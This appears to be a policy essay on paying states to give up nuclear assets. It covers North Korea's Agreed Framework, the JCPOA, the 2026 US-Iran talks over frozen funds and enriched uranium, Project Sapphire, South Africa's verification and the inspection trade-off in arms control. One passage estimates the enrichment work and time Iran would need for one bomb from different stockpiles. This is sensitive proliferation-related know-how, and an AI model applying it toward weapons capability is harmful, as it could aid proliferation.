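Many critics of the agreement think that North Korea cheated from early on, collecting oil for pausing its plutonium programme while it worked on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The *Agreed Framework* did not mention enrichment, but in it North Korea promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea had begun work on a centrifuge programme about two years earlier. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

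The evidence is weaker on how far the programme had advanced by 2002. An American intelligence official told senators in 2007 that he had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. The plant that Hecker saw was new, so its existence does not prove that North Korea had a large programme eight years earlier. Washington had also worried about other hidden sites. Congressional Research Service (2001) listed secret weapons facilities among the unresolved questions of verification, and inspectors could miss them even if they monitored the freeze perfectly.

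Others argue that the United States underdelivered first. KEDO missed at least four of its first seven October deadlines for oil, and by 2001 the reactors were many years behind schedule. Deming told the senators in 1998 that North Korea had kept its basic commitments. He insisted that Washington had too, because the oil had always arrived within the calendar year. But according to GAO's figures, the last of the oil for 1997 arrived in January 1998.

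Relations worsened in 2002. *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* notes that a leaked American policy review listed North Korea among the countries against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons. North Korea could argue that this broke the promised assurance. Washington replied that the assurance applied only to states that met their NPT obligations.

The two governments also disagreed about when inspections should begin. The United States wanted them to start soon because the IAEA expected to need three or four years to reconstruct North Korea's past production. North Korea answered that the text required full compliance only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which was still far off. Each position had some merit, because the agreement set a deadline for finishing the inspections but not for starting them.

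The slow deliveries may help to explain North Korea's secret enrichment programme, though they don't excuse it, since it broke the agreement. A government that saw the reactors fall years behind schedule and Congress dispute the oil money could reasonably doubt that it would ever receive everything it had been promised, and enrichment gave it a fallback. This explanation is much weaker if the first centrifuges arrived in the mid-1990s, before the delays were obvious. The underdelivery is well documented, but the available evidence does not settle when the centrifuges arrived.

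In *Nuclear Bargaining*, Reardon (2010) concludes that offers of benefits succeeded with North Korea and that threats and sanctions led it to escalate. The successes he cites are the inspections North Korea accepted by 1992, its 1993 decision to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT, and the 1994 agreement itself. These are good evidence that compensation can win a concession from a hostile state, but weaker evidence of how to keep one for a decade.

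Compensation that was easier to divide might have lasted longer. Ten 200-megawatt coal-fired stations would have matched the two reactors' capacity, and North Korea could have used each one as soon as it was finished. KEDO could have tied each station to a part of the inspections or the dismantling. Gallucci agreed that conventional plants would have been better and said the Americans had tried to negotiate for them, but North Korea insisted on modern nuclear technology. In 2000 the Clinton administration considered replacing one of the two reactors with a conventional plant, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. By then KEDO had been preparing the site for about three years.

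## Payments that can be taken back: Iran's enriched uranium

North Korea's oil depended on Congress approving money every year, and its reactors needed a decade of construction. Sanctions relief is a much quicker form of compensation. A government can lift its restrictions on another state's trade, often with one signature, and can reimpose them almost as easily.

### How a government pays by lifting sanctions

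The United States bars its own citizens and firms from most business with Iran. It also uses secondary sanctions, which threaten to cut foreign companies and banks off from the American financial system if they deal with Iran. Some countries kept buying Iranian oil under these rules but paid into accounts that Iran could not freely use. Iran's frozen funds are mainly this oil income. The News International's *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (2026) gives an estimated total of $100 billion for the frozen funds.

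Releasing Iran's frozen funds costs American taxpayers nothing because the money already belongs to Iran, though the United States gives up leverage and may dislike what Iran buys. The release may also be worth less to Iran than the amount released. Releasing $20 billion is worth the full $20 billion to Iran only if it expected never to recover the money. If it expected to recover the funds in ten years anyway, they were already worth about $9.3 billion at a discount rate of 8%, so early release adds only about $10.7 billion.

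Permission to sell oil can be worth more than either sum. Selling a million barrels a day at $80 a barrel brings in about $29 billion a year, so 75 days of sales would match a release of $6 billion.

The payer can take back some kinds of relief more fully than others. If Washington cancels a waiver for oil exports, Iran loses later sales but keeps what it has already earned and spent. Washington can freeze money in a restricted bank account until Iran spends it, but can't take back cash once Iran has it. A law repealing sanctions would be the hardest form of relief for a later president to undo, but also the hardest to get through Congress.

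Before the 2026 talks began, Iran had learned that it could lose access to money in a restricted account. In 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of its oil income moved from South Korean banks to Qatar. According to Pakistan Telegraph's *Iranian President Pezeshkian says USD 6 billion frozen in Qatar to be released*, Iran lost access to the money after the Hamas attack on Israel that October. By then Iran had kept its side of the exchange by freeing its American prisoners, but it lost the payment because of a war that the exchange did not cover.

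A payer needs this power to protect itself against cheating, because it lets the payer stop paying at once without using force. But the payer can also use it when the other state has not cheated, if a new president takes office or the current one changes his mind.

### The exchange of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, though it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed at the time of the deal.

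Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia in December 2015 to get under the limit, and received natural uranium in return. Kazakhstan supplied some of this uranium, and Norway helped pay for it. Enrichment plants start from natural uranium, so Iran recovered its raw material but lost the work its centrifuges had done. Once the shipments had arrived, neither side depended on the other's promises for this part of the deal, and no later American president could take the natural uranium back.

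Some of Iran's other steps were easier to reverse than others. It filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, but it stored its surplus centrifuges in Iran under IAEA monitoring.

Iran had to complete its nuclear steps before it received sanctions relief. The United States and the European Union had prepared the legal orders to lift sanctions in advance, and these took effect on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done so. Iran therefore had to rely more on the IAEA's judgement than on a new political decision in Washington. It regained the right to sell oil to Europe and access to large sums held abroad. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of this money.

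The deal also made it easy to bring back the UN sanctions. Normally, Russia or China can veto a new sanctions resolution in the Security Council. Under the JCPOA, any participant could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old sanctions would then return automatically unless the council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and no other member could then block the return of sanctions. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments.

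The threat of renewed sanctions reduced the value of the relief even while the relief was in force. Suppose a foreign company could build a plant in Iran for 100 that would earn 20 a year. Without political risk, it would recover its money in five years. But suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that sanctions return before the year's income arrives and end the business for good. The plant's expected lifetime earnings fall to 80, so the company does not build it. The payer gives up the same leverage, but Iran gets less investment in return. This helps explain why Iranians were disappointed with the deal well before it broke down, and why many large European banks stayed away.

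### One government withdraws the payment

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

The European governments wanted to preserve the exchange, but they could not make their companies trade. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract in 2017 and gave it up in 2018. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft Iran's national airline had ordered. Six powers and the EU had negotiated the payment with Iran, but most of it depended on the United States.

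Iran stayed within the limits for another year. It broke the caps on its stock and on the level of enrichment in July 2019, began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% in April 2021, a level it had never reached before the deal. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran could rebuild its stock easily because it had kept its engineers, centrifuges and supply of uranium.

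Critics of the JCPOA objected that Iran would keep the money after the caps on enrichment expired in 2031. This is a fair objection to the terms, but the US withdrawal did not fix the problem. It left Iran with little to lose by enriching, and Iran exceeded the limits 12 years before they were due to expire.

The United States tried to restore the UN sanctions in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures. Britain, France and Germany triggered the sanctions' return on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The sanctions came back a month later, over Russian and Chinese objections. The three governments had offered to wait if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Their right to restore the sanctions would have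 lapsed on 18 October, so they had a reason to use the threat before then.

### From $6 billion to $20 billion

A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. That month the United States and Iran discussed a direct exchange of frozen funds for enriched uranium. According to Hindustan Times' *Uranium compromise*, relaying a report by the American news site Axios, the United States was first ready to release $6 billion for food, medicine and other humanitarian supplies. Iran asked for $27 billion, and the latest figure under discussion was $20 billion. If the report is right, Washington had moved two-thirds of the way towards Iran's demand.

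These numbers come from four unnamed sources, two of them American officials. Mediaite's *US Weighs Releasing $20B in Cash to Iran for Enriched Uranium* reports that one official called the idea "one of many discussions". Trump promptly denied that any money would change hands, but he did not specifically address releasing money that already belonged to Iran.

Iran had nearly 2,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 450 kilograms enriched to 60%. If the $20 billion was mainly for the 60% material, the price was about $44 million a kilogram. Ukraine received fuel worth less than $30,000 for each kilogram of highly enriched uranium in its warheads. The comparison is rough because Ukraine's fuel was new wealth, while Iran would be recovering its own money. The April package would also have ended a war and paused enrichment. Washington wanted the pause to last 20 years, and Tehran wanted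 five.

By early June the dispute had shifted from the amount to the timing. Iran Herald's *US-Iran talks hit roadblock over Tehran's upfront demand* cites two unnamed sources who told the Jerusalem Post that Iran wanted "liquid cash" in the first phase, before taking any concrete steps. American officials refused to release anything without a significant Iranian move on the nuclear issue and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route that carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran also risked losing the money. i24NEWS's *Washington plans to reallocate Iranian assets to rebuild Gulf allies* (2026) relayed American reports that the Treasury planned to use frozen Iranian funds to pay for damage that Iran had done in the region since February.

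### The June memorandum

The two governments then agreed on a 14-point memorandum. American officials dictated it to reporters on 17 June, on condition of anonymity, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026). Iran's official news agency had released its own text by the next day, as China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) reported. The table follows the American version, which CNN printed in full in Treene, Liptak and Salem's *US releases official agreement with Iran*.

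| When | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Begins to lift its naval blockade, issues waivers for oil exports, undertakes to make frozen funds available | Arranges free passage through Hormuz for 60 days, keeps its nuclear programme as it is |
| Within 30 days | Ends the blockade | Clears mines and restores traffic |
| In a final deal, within 60 days unless both extend the talks | Agrees a schedule for ending all sanctions and a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction | Agrees how and when to deal with its enriched uranium |

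The uranium would be disposed of, at minimum by dilution on site, on the same schedule as the lifting of sanctions, so the negotiators meant to pair the largest American concession with the surrender of the stock. According to Weiss, Trump had told PBS News about three weeks earlier that he would not offer sanctions relief for the uranium.

The order of the steps favored Iran. Talks on a final deal would start only once Washington had begun lifting the blockade, allowing oil sales and releasing funds, and these measures had to continue during the talks. On paper, the United States received a truce and an open strait in return. Iran would still hold all its uranium when the nuclear talks began and would earn money from oil while they continued, so it had little reason to hurry.

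The United States answered that it could stop the relief at any time. An unnamed official told reporters that the memorandum provided "a dial", with Iran getting more relief for better behaviour. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

The two sides could read the promise about the frozen funds very differently. Under the memorandum, the funds were to become "fully usable" for payments to anyone Iran's central bank chose, through a procedure to be agreed later. The Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported a much narrower plan, under which Iran would draw the $6 billion in Qatar in phases over 60 days, provided that Hormuz reopened and the talks advanced. Pakistan Telegraph adds that Iran could spend the money only on humanitarian and other permitted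 goods, mostly from the United States. The News International describes the plan as a possible model for releasing more of the $100 billion.

Within a week the two governments disagreed about whether the payment had started. The United States tied the funds to future Iranian commitments, while Iran claimed it had already received some of the money and some sanctions relief, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). China Daily's *US says talks with Iran to resume* (2026) reported on 30 June that Iranian officials were still describing the $6 billion as money Qatar would release.

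The $300 billion was the least certain part of the compensation. The United States undertook to develop a plan with regional partners but did not promise to pay. Qatar's prime minister called the fund "aspirational" and said that Gulf states could finance it if the two sides reached a final settlement, according to The Express Tribune's *Qatar says proposed $300B Iran reconstruction fund remains 'aspirational'* (2026). Washington had reportedly been planning to use Iranian money for repairs in those same states. Nor could Washington fulfill the promise to end UN sanctions by itself, since the Security Council would have to agree.

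### After the memorandum

The deal soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. The parties never reached the exchange of uranium for sanctions relief, so we can learn little from the deal's failure about whether the nuclear terms could have worked.

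By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). American envoys and Araghchi exchanged messages through mediators at the United Nations in September, but CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) reported no concessions from either side.

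The Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported two sets of terms in the autumn, both from unnamed sources. A draft described at the end of October would have sent the highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country or diluted it. Each side's concessions would depend on independent verification of the other's, and China might act as guarantor, according to NDTV Profit's *Uranium Stockpile Transfer, Strait Of Hormuz Reopening*. The Qatari-Pakistani proposal followed in early November. Iran would dilute its 60% uranium, possibly with help from a third country, and could go on enriching to 3.67%. It would receive $6 billion to $9 billion once the parties reached a deal, and Washington would lift the blockade at the same time as Hormuz reopened.

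The November terms included compensation besides the sum offered, so the total price had not necessarily fallen by more than half since April. In April Washington wanted Iran to halt enrichment for 20 years, but in November it was reportedly ready to let enrichment continue. Iran would have been compensated partly by being allowed to keep its centrifuges running. The end of the blockade was also worth a lot of money, since Iran could export oil again.

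The proposal did not lead to an agreement. By 21 November the talks were deadlocked over the uranium, according to an unnamed source cited in TASS's *US-Iran talks come to a deadlock over disagreements on uranium*. The United States wanted a clear plan for eliminating the stock and a written guarantee that Iran would not resume enrichment. Iran refused to send the uranium abroad.

In early December the two sides seemed further apart. A Qatari official said on 1 December that mediators were still in contact with everyone involved. But Trump said Washington no longer sought a deal and wanted a long-term end to the war, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*, which draws on Reuters and AFP. A few days later an unnamed American official told Axios that no talks were under way and Washington would make no concessions just to get a meeting. Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء...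 لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*, an Arabic summary of that report, adds that Iran wanted sanctions and the blockade lifted first, and that Trump had put off his next decision until the new year.

### Diluted at home or shipped abroad

Each side wants its own concession to be easy to reverse and the other's to be permanent. Iran wants cash that nobody can freeze again and wants to keep its uranium at home, where it could enrich the material again. The United States wants to pay through waivers and restricted accounts and to have the uranium leave Iran permanently.

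The dispute over place is partly about the rebuild cost, which physics makes fairly easy to estimate. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. If a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)),

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies this to 25 kilograms of uranium at 90%, roughly enough for one bomb. It assumes 5,000 first-generation centrifuges, close to the number the 2015 deal allowed, each doing about one unit of work a year. The waste contains 20%, 2% and 0.3% uranium-235 in the three cases.

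| What Iran starts from | Feed needed | Work for one bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60% | 44 kg | 56 units | 4 days |
| Uranium diluted to 3.67% | 1,320 kg | 880 units | 9 weeks |
| Natural uranium only | 5,460 kg | 4,800 units | 50 weeks |

The ratios between the rows matter more than the number of days. The times don't include rearranging the centrifuges or building the weapon. Newer centrifuges would be several times faster, and nobody outside Iran can be sure how many centrifuges of any kind survived the bombing.

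Diluting the uranium to 3.67% makes the first bomb take about 16 times as much work. Dilution protects even better against Iran recovering everything it gave up, because re-enriching the diluted uranium to get back 450 kilograms at 60% would take about 19,000 units, or nearly four years on the same machines. But if Iran keeps the diluted uranium, a first bomb takes only about a fifth of the work it would take from natural uranium. This is a good reason for Washington to want the material out of the country, and it explains why the JCPOA capped the stock of low-enriched uranium as well as the level of enrichment.

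Export has a serious disadvantage for Iran, because if the United States stops paying after the uranium has gone, Iran cannot enrich it again and has to start from natural uranium. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated in November that the uranium would not leave, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. National pride is part of the reason for this refusal, but Iran also lost its payment in 2018 and again in 2023, which gives it a practical reason to keep the uranium in the country.

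The parties might narrow this gap by negotiating over the level of dilution. The June memorandum required dilution on site but did not specify a level. Diluting the 60% uranium to the natural level of 0.7% would produce about 65 tonnes of material, compared with about eight tonnes at 3.67%. Making a first bomb would then take as much work as if Iran had shipped the stock abroad, even though the uranium would stay in Iran. However, Iran would give up nearly all the enrichment work in the stock, so it would presumably ask for more compensation than for dilution to 3.67%. Iran could also ship out the diluted uranium in exchange for natural uranium or finished reactor fuel, in a swap like that of 2015.

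### Money before or after dilution

As in the deal with North Korea, the side that delivers first takes the greater risk. Paying into a restricted account is safer for the United States, but Iran then bears most of the risk until it has spent the money.

The interim agreement that preceded the JCPOA handled this by releasing money to Iran as it did the work. Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen funds in eight instalments between February and July 2014. Two of them, of $450 million each, depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was diluting part of its uranium enriched to 20%.

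The same method would fit the terms discussed in April. Iran could dilute the 450 kilograms in ten batches, each holding about one bomb's worth of material, and receive $2 billion each time the IAEA confirmed that a batch had been diluted. Iran would value money it could spend at once more than the same sum in a restricted account, so Washington might get the uranium for less. But the last batch would be the hardest to buy, like the last warheads in an arsenal, because it would still be enough for one bomb. The later payments could be larger for this reason, though Iran would then have to trust Washington to pay more of the money later. Before diluting any uranium, Iran would also have to dig it out of underground sites that the United States had bombed.

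By mid-November Iran had told mediators that it would reopen the Strait of Hormuz if Washington met seven conditions, according to TASS. Under the plan in Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours*, Washington would meet all seven conditions, including lifting sanctions, releasing the frozen assets and compensating Iran for war damage, on the first day, and Iran would reopen the strait on the second. Iran could close the strait again within days, but Washington could not recover compensation that Iran had spent. By the time talks on a final agreement began, Washington would have little left to offer for the uranium except a promise not to restore the sanctions.

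Even a well-designed schedule of payments would not deal with Iran's fear of another attack. Araghchi asked in November what the point of an agreement is if it is "violated two months later and war resumes". The June memorandum had already included a promise not to attack, and provided for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal. The council had also endorsed the JCPOA, which the United States left three years later. China could perhaps make American promises about money more believable, for instance by holding Iran's funds in a bank that does no business in dollars, but it is much less likely to fight to protect Iran.

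## Proving that the asset is gone and the payment made

The instalments Iran received in 2014 depended partly on the IAEA confirming that Iran was diluting its uranium. Any such payment schedule needs someone who can check that each side has done its part. The buyer needs proof that the declared asset is gone and that the other state has not hidden another one, while that state needs proof that the payment has arrived. Inspectors can weigh a declared stock of uranium, but they cannot detect a second stock somewhere else by doing so.

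The Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2020) makes the same distinction in the IAEA's work. Inspectors check that a state can account for its nuclear material. In states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, they also try to provide credible assurance that no undeclared material or activities exist. The second task is much harder, as North Korea's undeclared enrichment programme showed.

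### Uranium carried away from Kazakhstan

A buyer that takes the asset home has the best proof that the giver no longer holds it. In November 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in a secret operation called Project Sapphire.

The Soviet Union had left the uranium, meant for submarine fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022), Kazakhstan had no use for it and decided to offer it to the United States. In September 1993 the plant's director told American diplomats about the uranium but not how much there was. That December he sent them a note reading "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos."

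The Americans checked the uranium before they bought it. An engineer took 11 samples in early 1994, and laboratory tests confirmed the enrichment. According to the National Security Archive (2014), a team of 31 then spent four weeks at the plant packing the uranium into 448 containers. The final weight was 581 kilograms, close to what the director had promised.

The two governments never published the price. The Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country* quotes Jeffrey Starr, the Pentagon official in charge, who said the United States paid market value and kept the sum secret at Kazakhstan's request. Kazakhstan wanted more than market value, and Starr recalled one of its officials telling him, "You're giving me what I already have." Washington therefore added a $20 million aid package.

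Outside estimates of the total range from $10 million to about $100 million. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives $10 million to $20 million, and the Kazakh analyst Laumulin (1995), in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies*, gives $15 million to $30 million. A newspaper account reposted in neweurasia's *Half a ton of uranium and a long flight* gives about $27 million, and a Pentagon source in Time's *Arms Control* spoke of about $100 million. Russia's uranium contract with the United States implied a price of about $24,000 per kilogram of HEU, at which the Kazakh stock would be worth about $14 million. Adding the aid package brings the total to $34 million, so the $100 million estimate is probably much too high.

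Kazakhstan gave up the uranium before it knew the full compensation it would receive. Starr said that serious negotiations over the aid began only once the uranium was in the United States, and he took this as a sign of trust. Kazakhstan also gave up little by going first, because it did not want the material and thieves might have stolen it.

Project Sapphire proved that 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had left Kazakhstan, but it could not prove that none remained, because nobody had a reliable inventory. Workers at the Ulba plant had recorded quantities by hand. A Russian official said that the shipment could have contained only 194 kilograms, about a third of what the Americans weighed. If the buyer had relied on Russian records alone, a seller could have kept the other 387 kilograms and appeared to have delivered everything.

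Officials claimed at the time that Kazakhstan had no significant nuclear stockpiles apart from the material in its missiles. But in 2001 a joint project began moving 2,900 kilograms of reactor fuel, enriched to 26%, from Aktau to Ulba for down-blending. That fuel contained about 750 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the whole Sapphire shipment. It belonged to a known power reactor and was far from weapons grade, so its existence does not mean that Kazakhstan had cheated. But it does show that a true statement about one stock can leave out a large amount of material held elsewhere.

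The United States also had to show that it would not use the uranium in its own weapons, where it would have been just as useful. According to *International Safeguarding Sapphire Materials* (1996), it offered to place the uranium under IAEA safeguards to show that the processing was transparent and irreversible. Andrews's *Staff Observations of Department of Energy (DOE) and Lockheed Martin Energy Systems' Support of Project Sapphire* records that the last of the uranium left the government's Oak Ridge plant in October 1995 for a private company, which was to blend it down into reactor fuel. Sometimes a third party can hold the material so that neither side has to worry about how the other will use it. Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

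### Counting South Africa's uranium backwards

South Africa dismantled its six bombs in 1990 and 1991 and joined the NPT in July 1991. In its first declaration to the IAEA, it reported its enriched uranium but not that some had come from weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs only in March 1993, after officials had destroyed most of the weapons programme's documents. Inspectors then had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

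The inspectors started with the pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which had enriched the uranium for the bombs. All the uranium-235 that entered the plant in natural uranium had to leave it in either the enriched product or the depleted waste. From years of operating records, the inspectors could estimate how much had gone in and how much was in the waste. The difference should have matched the amount in the enriched uranium that South Africa declared.

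An error in measuring the waste that is far too small to notice in a single reading could make this calculation miss enough uranium-235 for a weapon. Suppose a plant has processed 400 tonnes of natural uranium, nearly all of which became waste. If the waste contains 0.01 percentage points less uranium-235 than the plant recorded, the plant has produced 40 kilograms more uranium-235 than it declared. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* describes as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

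The inspectors' first calculations left an apparent gap in the uranium figures. More work on the records and the waste narrowed it, and in September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of an incomplete declaration. The IAEA had judged the figures consistent within their margin of error, which did not prove that no uranium was missing.

South Africa's behaviour made the judgement easier to accept. It offered inspectors access to any site they reasonably asked to see, let them interview people who had worked on the bombs, and sealed its nuclear test shafts while they watched. It could be this open because it no longer expected an attack and had few military secrets left at the sites. Such openness would be much riskier for a government that still fears its inspectors' home countries.

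### When inspection helps an enemy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the fear that inspectors will learn more than whether a state is complying. Secret cheating is the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, but a state could address that worry by letting inspectors look wherever they needed to. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

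In practice, inspectors learn other things too. A team that searches a base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base, and may notice how badly equipped the soldiers are. The other side can use this information in a war or an arms race.

Monitoring must therefore be good enough that a state expects to be caught if it cheats, but it must not reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of detecting a secret programme to deter it, but any access that gives them more than a 40% chance would leave the inspected state dangerously vulnerable. No level of inspection would then meet both requirements, even though both sides would gain from the agreement.

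How much access inspectors need and how much the inspected state can tolerate both depend on what the deal limits. Inspectors need more access when the banned item is small, quick to make or hard to tell apart from civilian goods, as AI chips are. They also need more when the limit is zero, because a state that hides ten warheads gains far more if its rival has none than if each side openly keeps a hundred. The inspected state can tolerate less access when the sites contain other secrets. A ban on producing fissile material is easier to check than a ban on building it into weapons, because production happens in a few large plants, while weapons work could happen at many military bases.

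Some deals avoid the problem because each side can watch the other without entering its territory. Coe and Vaynman call these deals "closed" and those that need the inspected state's cooperation "open".

### Iraq's palaces

Their main case is Iraq, which had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials concluded that it had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded but found no such weapons.

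American intelligence could not have monitored Iraq from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Inspectors uncovered these only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. By 2002 American analysts were not surprised by the lack of evidence, because Iraq was so good at concealment.

Inspectors therefore had to visit the most sensitive places in Iraq. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an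 inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed were at such sites.

This is strong evidence that Saddam's fear was reasonable and that it affected what inspectors could see. Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without this fear, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war, which is harder to establish. By their own account, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely. Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. A government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has less reason to take risks to prove its innocence, so the lack of a credible payment may have contributed to the failure in Iraq, along with the problems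 of inspection.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into a presidential palace, but the United States invaded the following March. It is unclear whether the inspectors could have persuaded Washington if they had had more time.

### Agreements that passed the test

If Coe and Vaynman are right, successful agreements should be those that outsiders can monitor or whose inspections reveal little else. The Washington Naval Treaty fits, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one. The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft or armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscripts could quickly fill new units. Britain resisted the inspections these limits would have needed, partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were.

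SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, also fits. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, but by 1972, when SALT I was agreed, satellites could count missile silos.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because these missiles moved on trucks and satellites could not reliably track them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any place and any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own plants on those terms. The negotiators later found a narrower method, a sensor at one Soviet factory that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership also came to believe that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

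This case supports the theory but makes it harder to use for predictions. In the first round the trade-off looked too severe for any agreement, and a few years later it did not, although the missiles were the same. Better equipment explains some of the change, and improved relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably explain some too, since a state that no longer expects an attack has less to fear from inspectors. It is hard to judge how severe the trade-off was in a negotiation without looking at whether the negotiation succeeded.

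Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows that the problem arose in very important cases, but it doesn't show how much of that arming would have stopped without the problem.

Kazakhstan and South Africa did not fear their inspectors, and neither planned to use its asset again. The theory allows for such cases, but they show that intrusive inspection may be easiest to arrange when the buyer has the least need for it.

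### Payments as a substitute for inspectors

A state has reason not to cheat when

p × L > G,

where p is the chance that the other side detects the cheating, L is what the state loses if that happens, and G is what it gains by cheating. In this simple version, the state keeps the gain even if it is caught.

Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating and, if caught, loses 40 through sanctions, the only punishment. To deter cheating, inspectors need a better than 75% chance of detecting it, which might mean searching military bases. Now suppose the state also receives 6 a year for complying. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, these payments are worth 60 in total. If the buyer stops them when it detects cheating, the loss rises from 40 to 100, and the required chance of detection falls to 30%. Satellite pictures and visits to declared plants might be enough.

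Compensation can therefore replace some inspection if the buyer pays in instalments it can stop. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the payments lower the minimum level of monitoring, which may make a deal possible where none existed. But they do not make the inspected state safer. Saddam would have been just as easy to overthrow if Washington had paid him. Large payments could even increase the danger, because a buyer that wants to stop paying has more to gain from using what its inspectors have learned.

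False alarms weaken the effect. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the buyer concludes that a compliant state has cheated and ends the payments for good. The payments are then worth about 32 instead of 60, and the inspectors need at least a 42% chance of detecting real cheating. A buyer that wants to save money also has reason to treat doubtful evidence as proof. Ideally another body, such as the IAEA, would decide whether the state had cheated.

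The arithmetic also depends on both sides knowing the chance of detection. Nelson (2018) warns in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that negotiators usually lack such probabilities, and that the estimates they use may be subjective or poor guides to what will happen. Before 1991, nobody could have sensibly estimated the chance of discovering Iraq's biological programme. The condition is more useful for comparing two designs of an agreement than for judging whether either is safe.

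The longer a secret programme runs, the more likely inspectors are to detect it. If they have a 30% chance of detecting it each year, a programme that takes three years has only about a 34% chance of staying hidden. This doesn't help against cheating that succeeds in a few weeks.

### Showing that the payment arrived

Payments in goods are usually easy to check because the recipient can count what arrives. The goods Kazakhstan had received for its uranium by August 1997 included 102 computers, 80 printers, eight pursuit vehicles and 20 cameras, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Ukraine could count the fuel assemblies on each train from Russia. The parties may still disagree about what the goods are worth.

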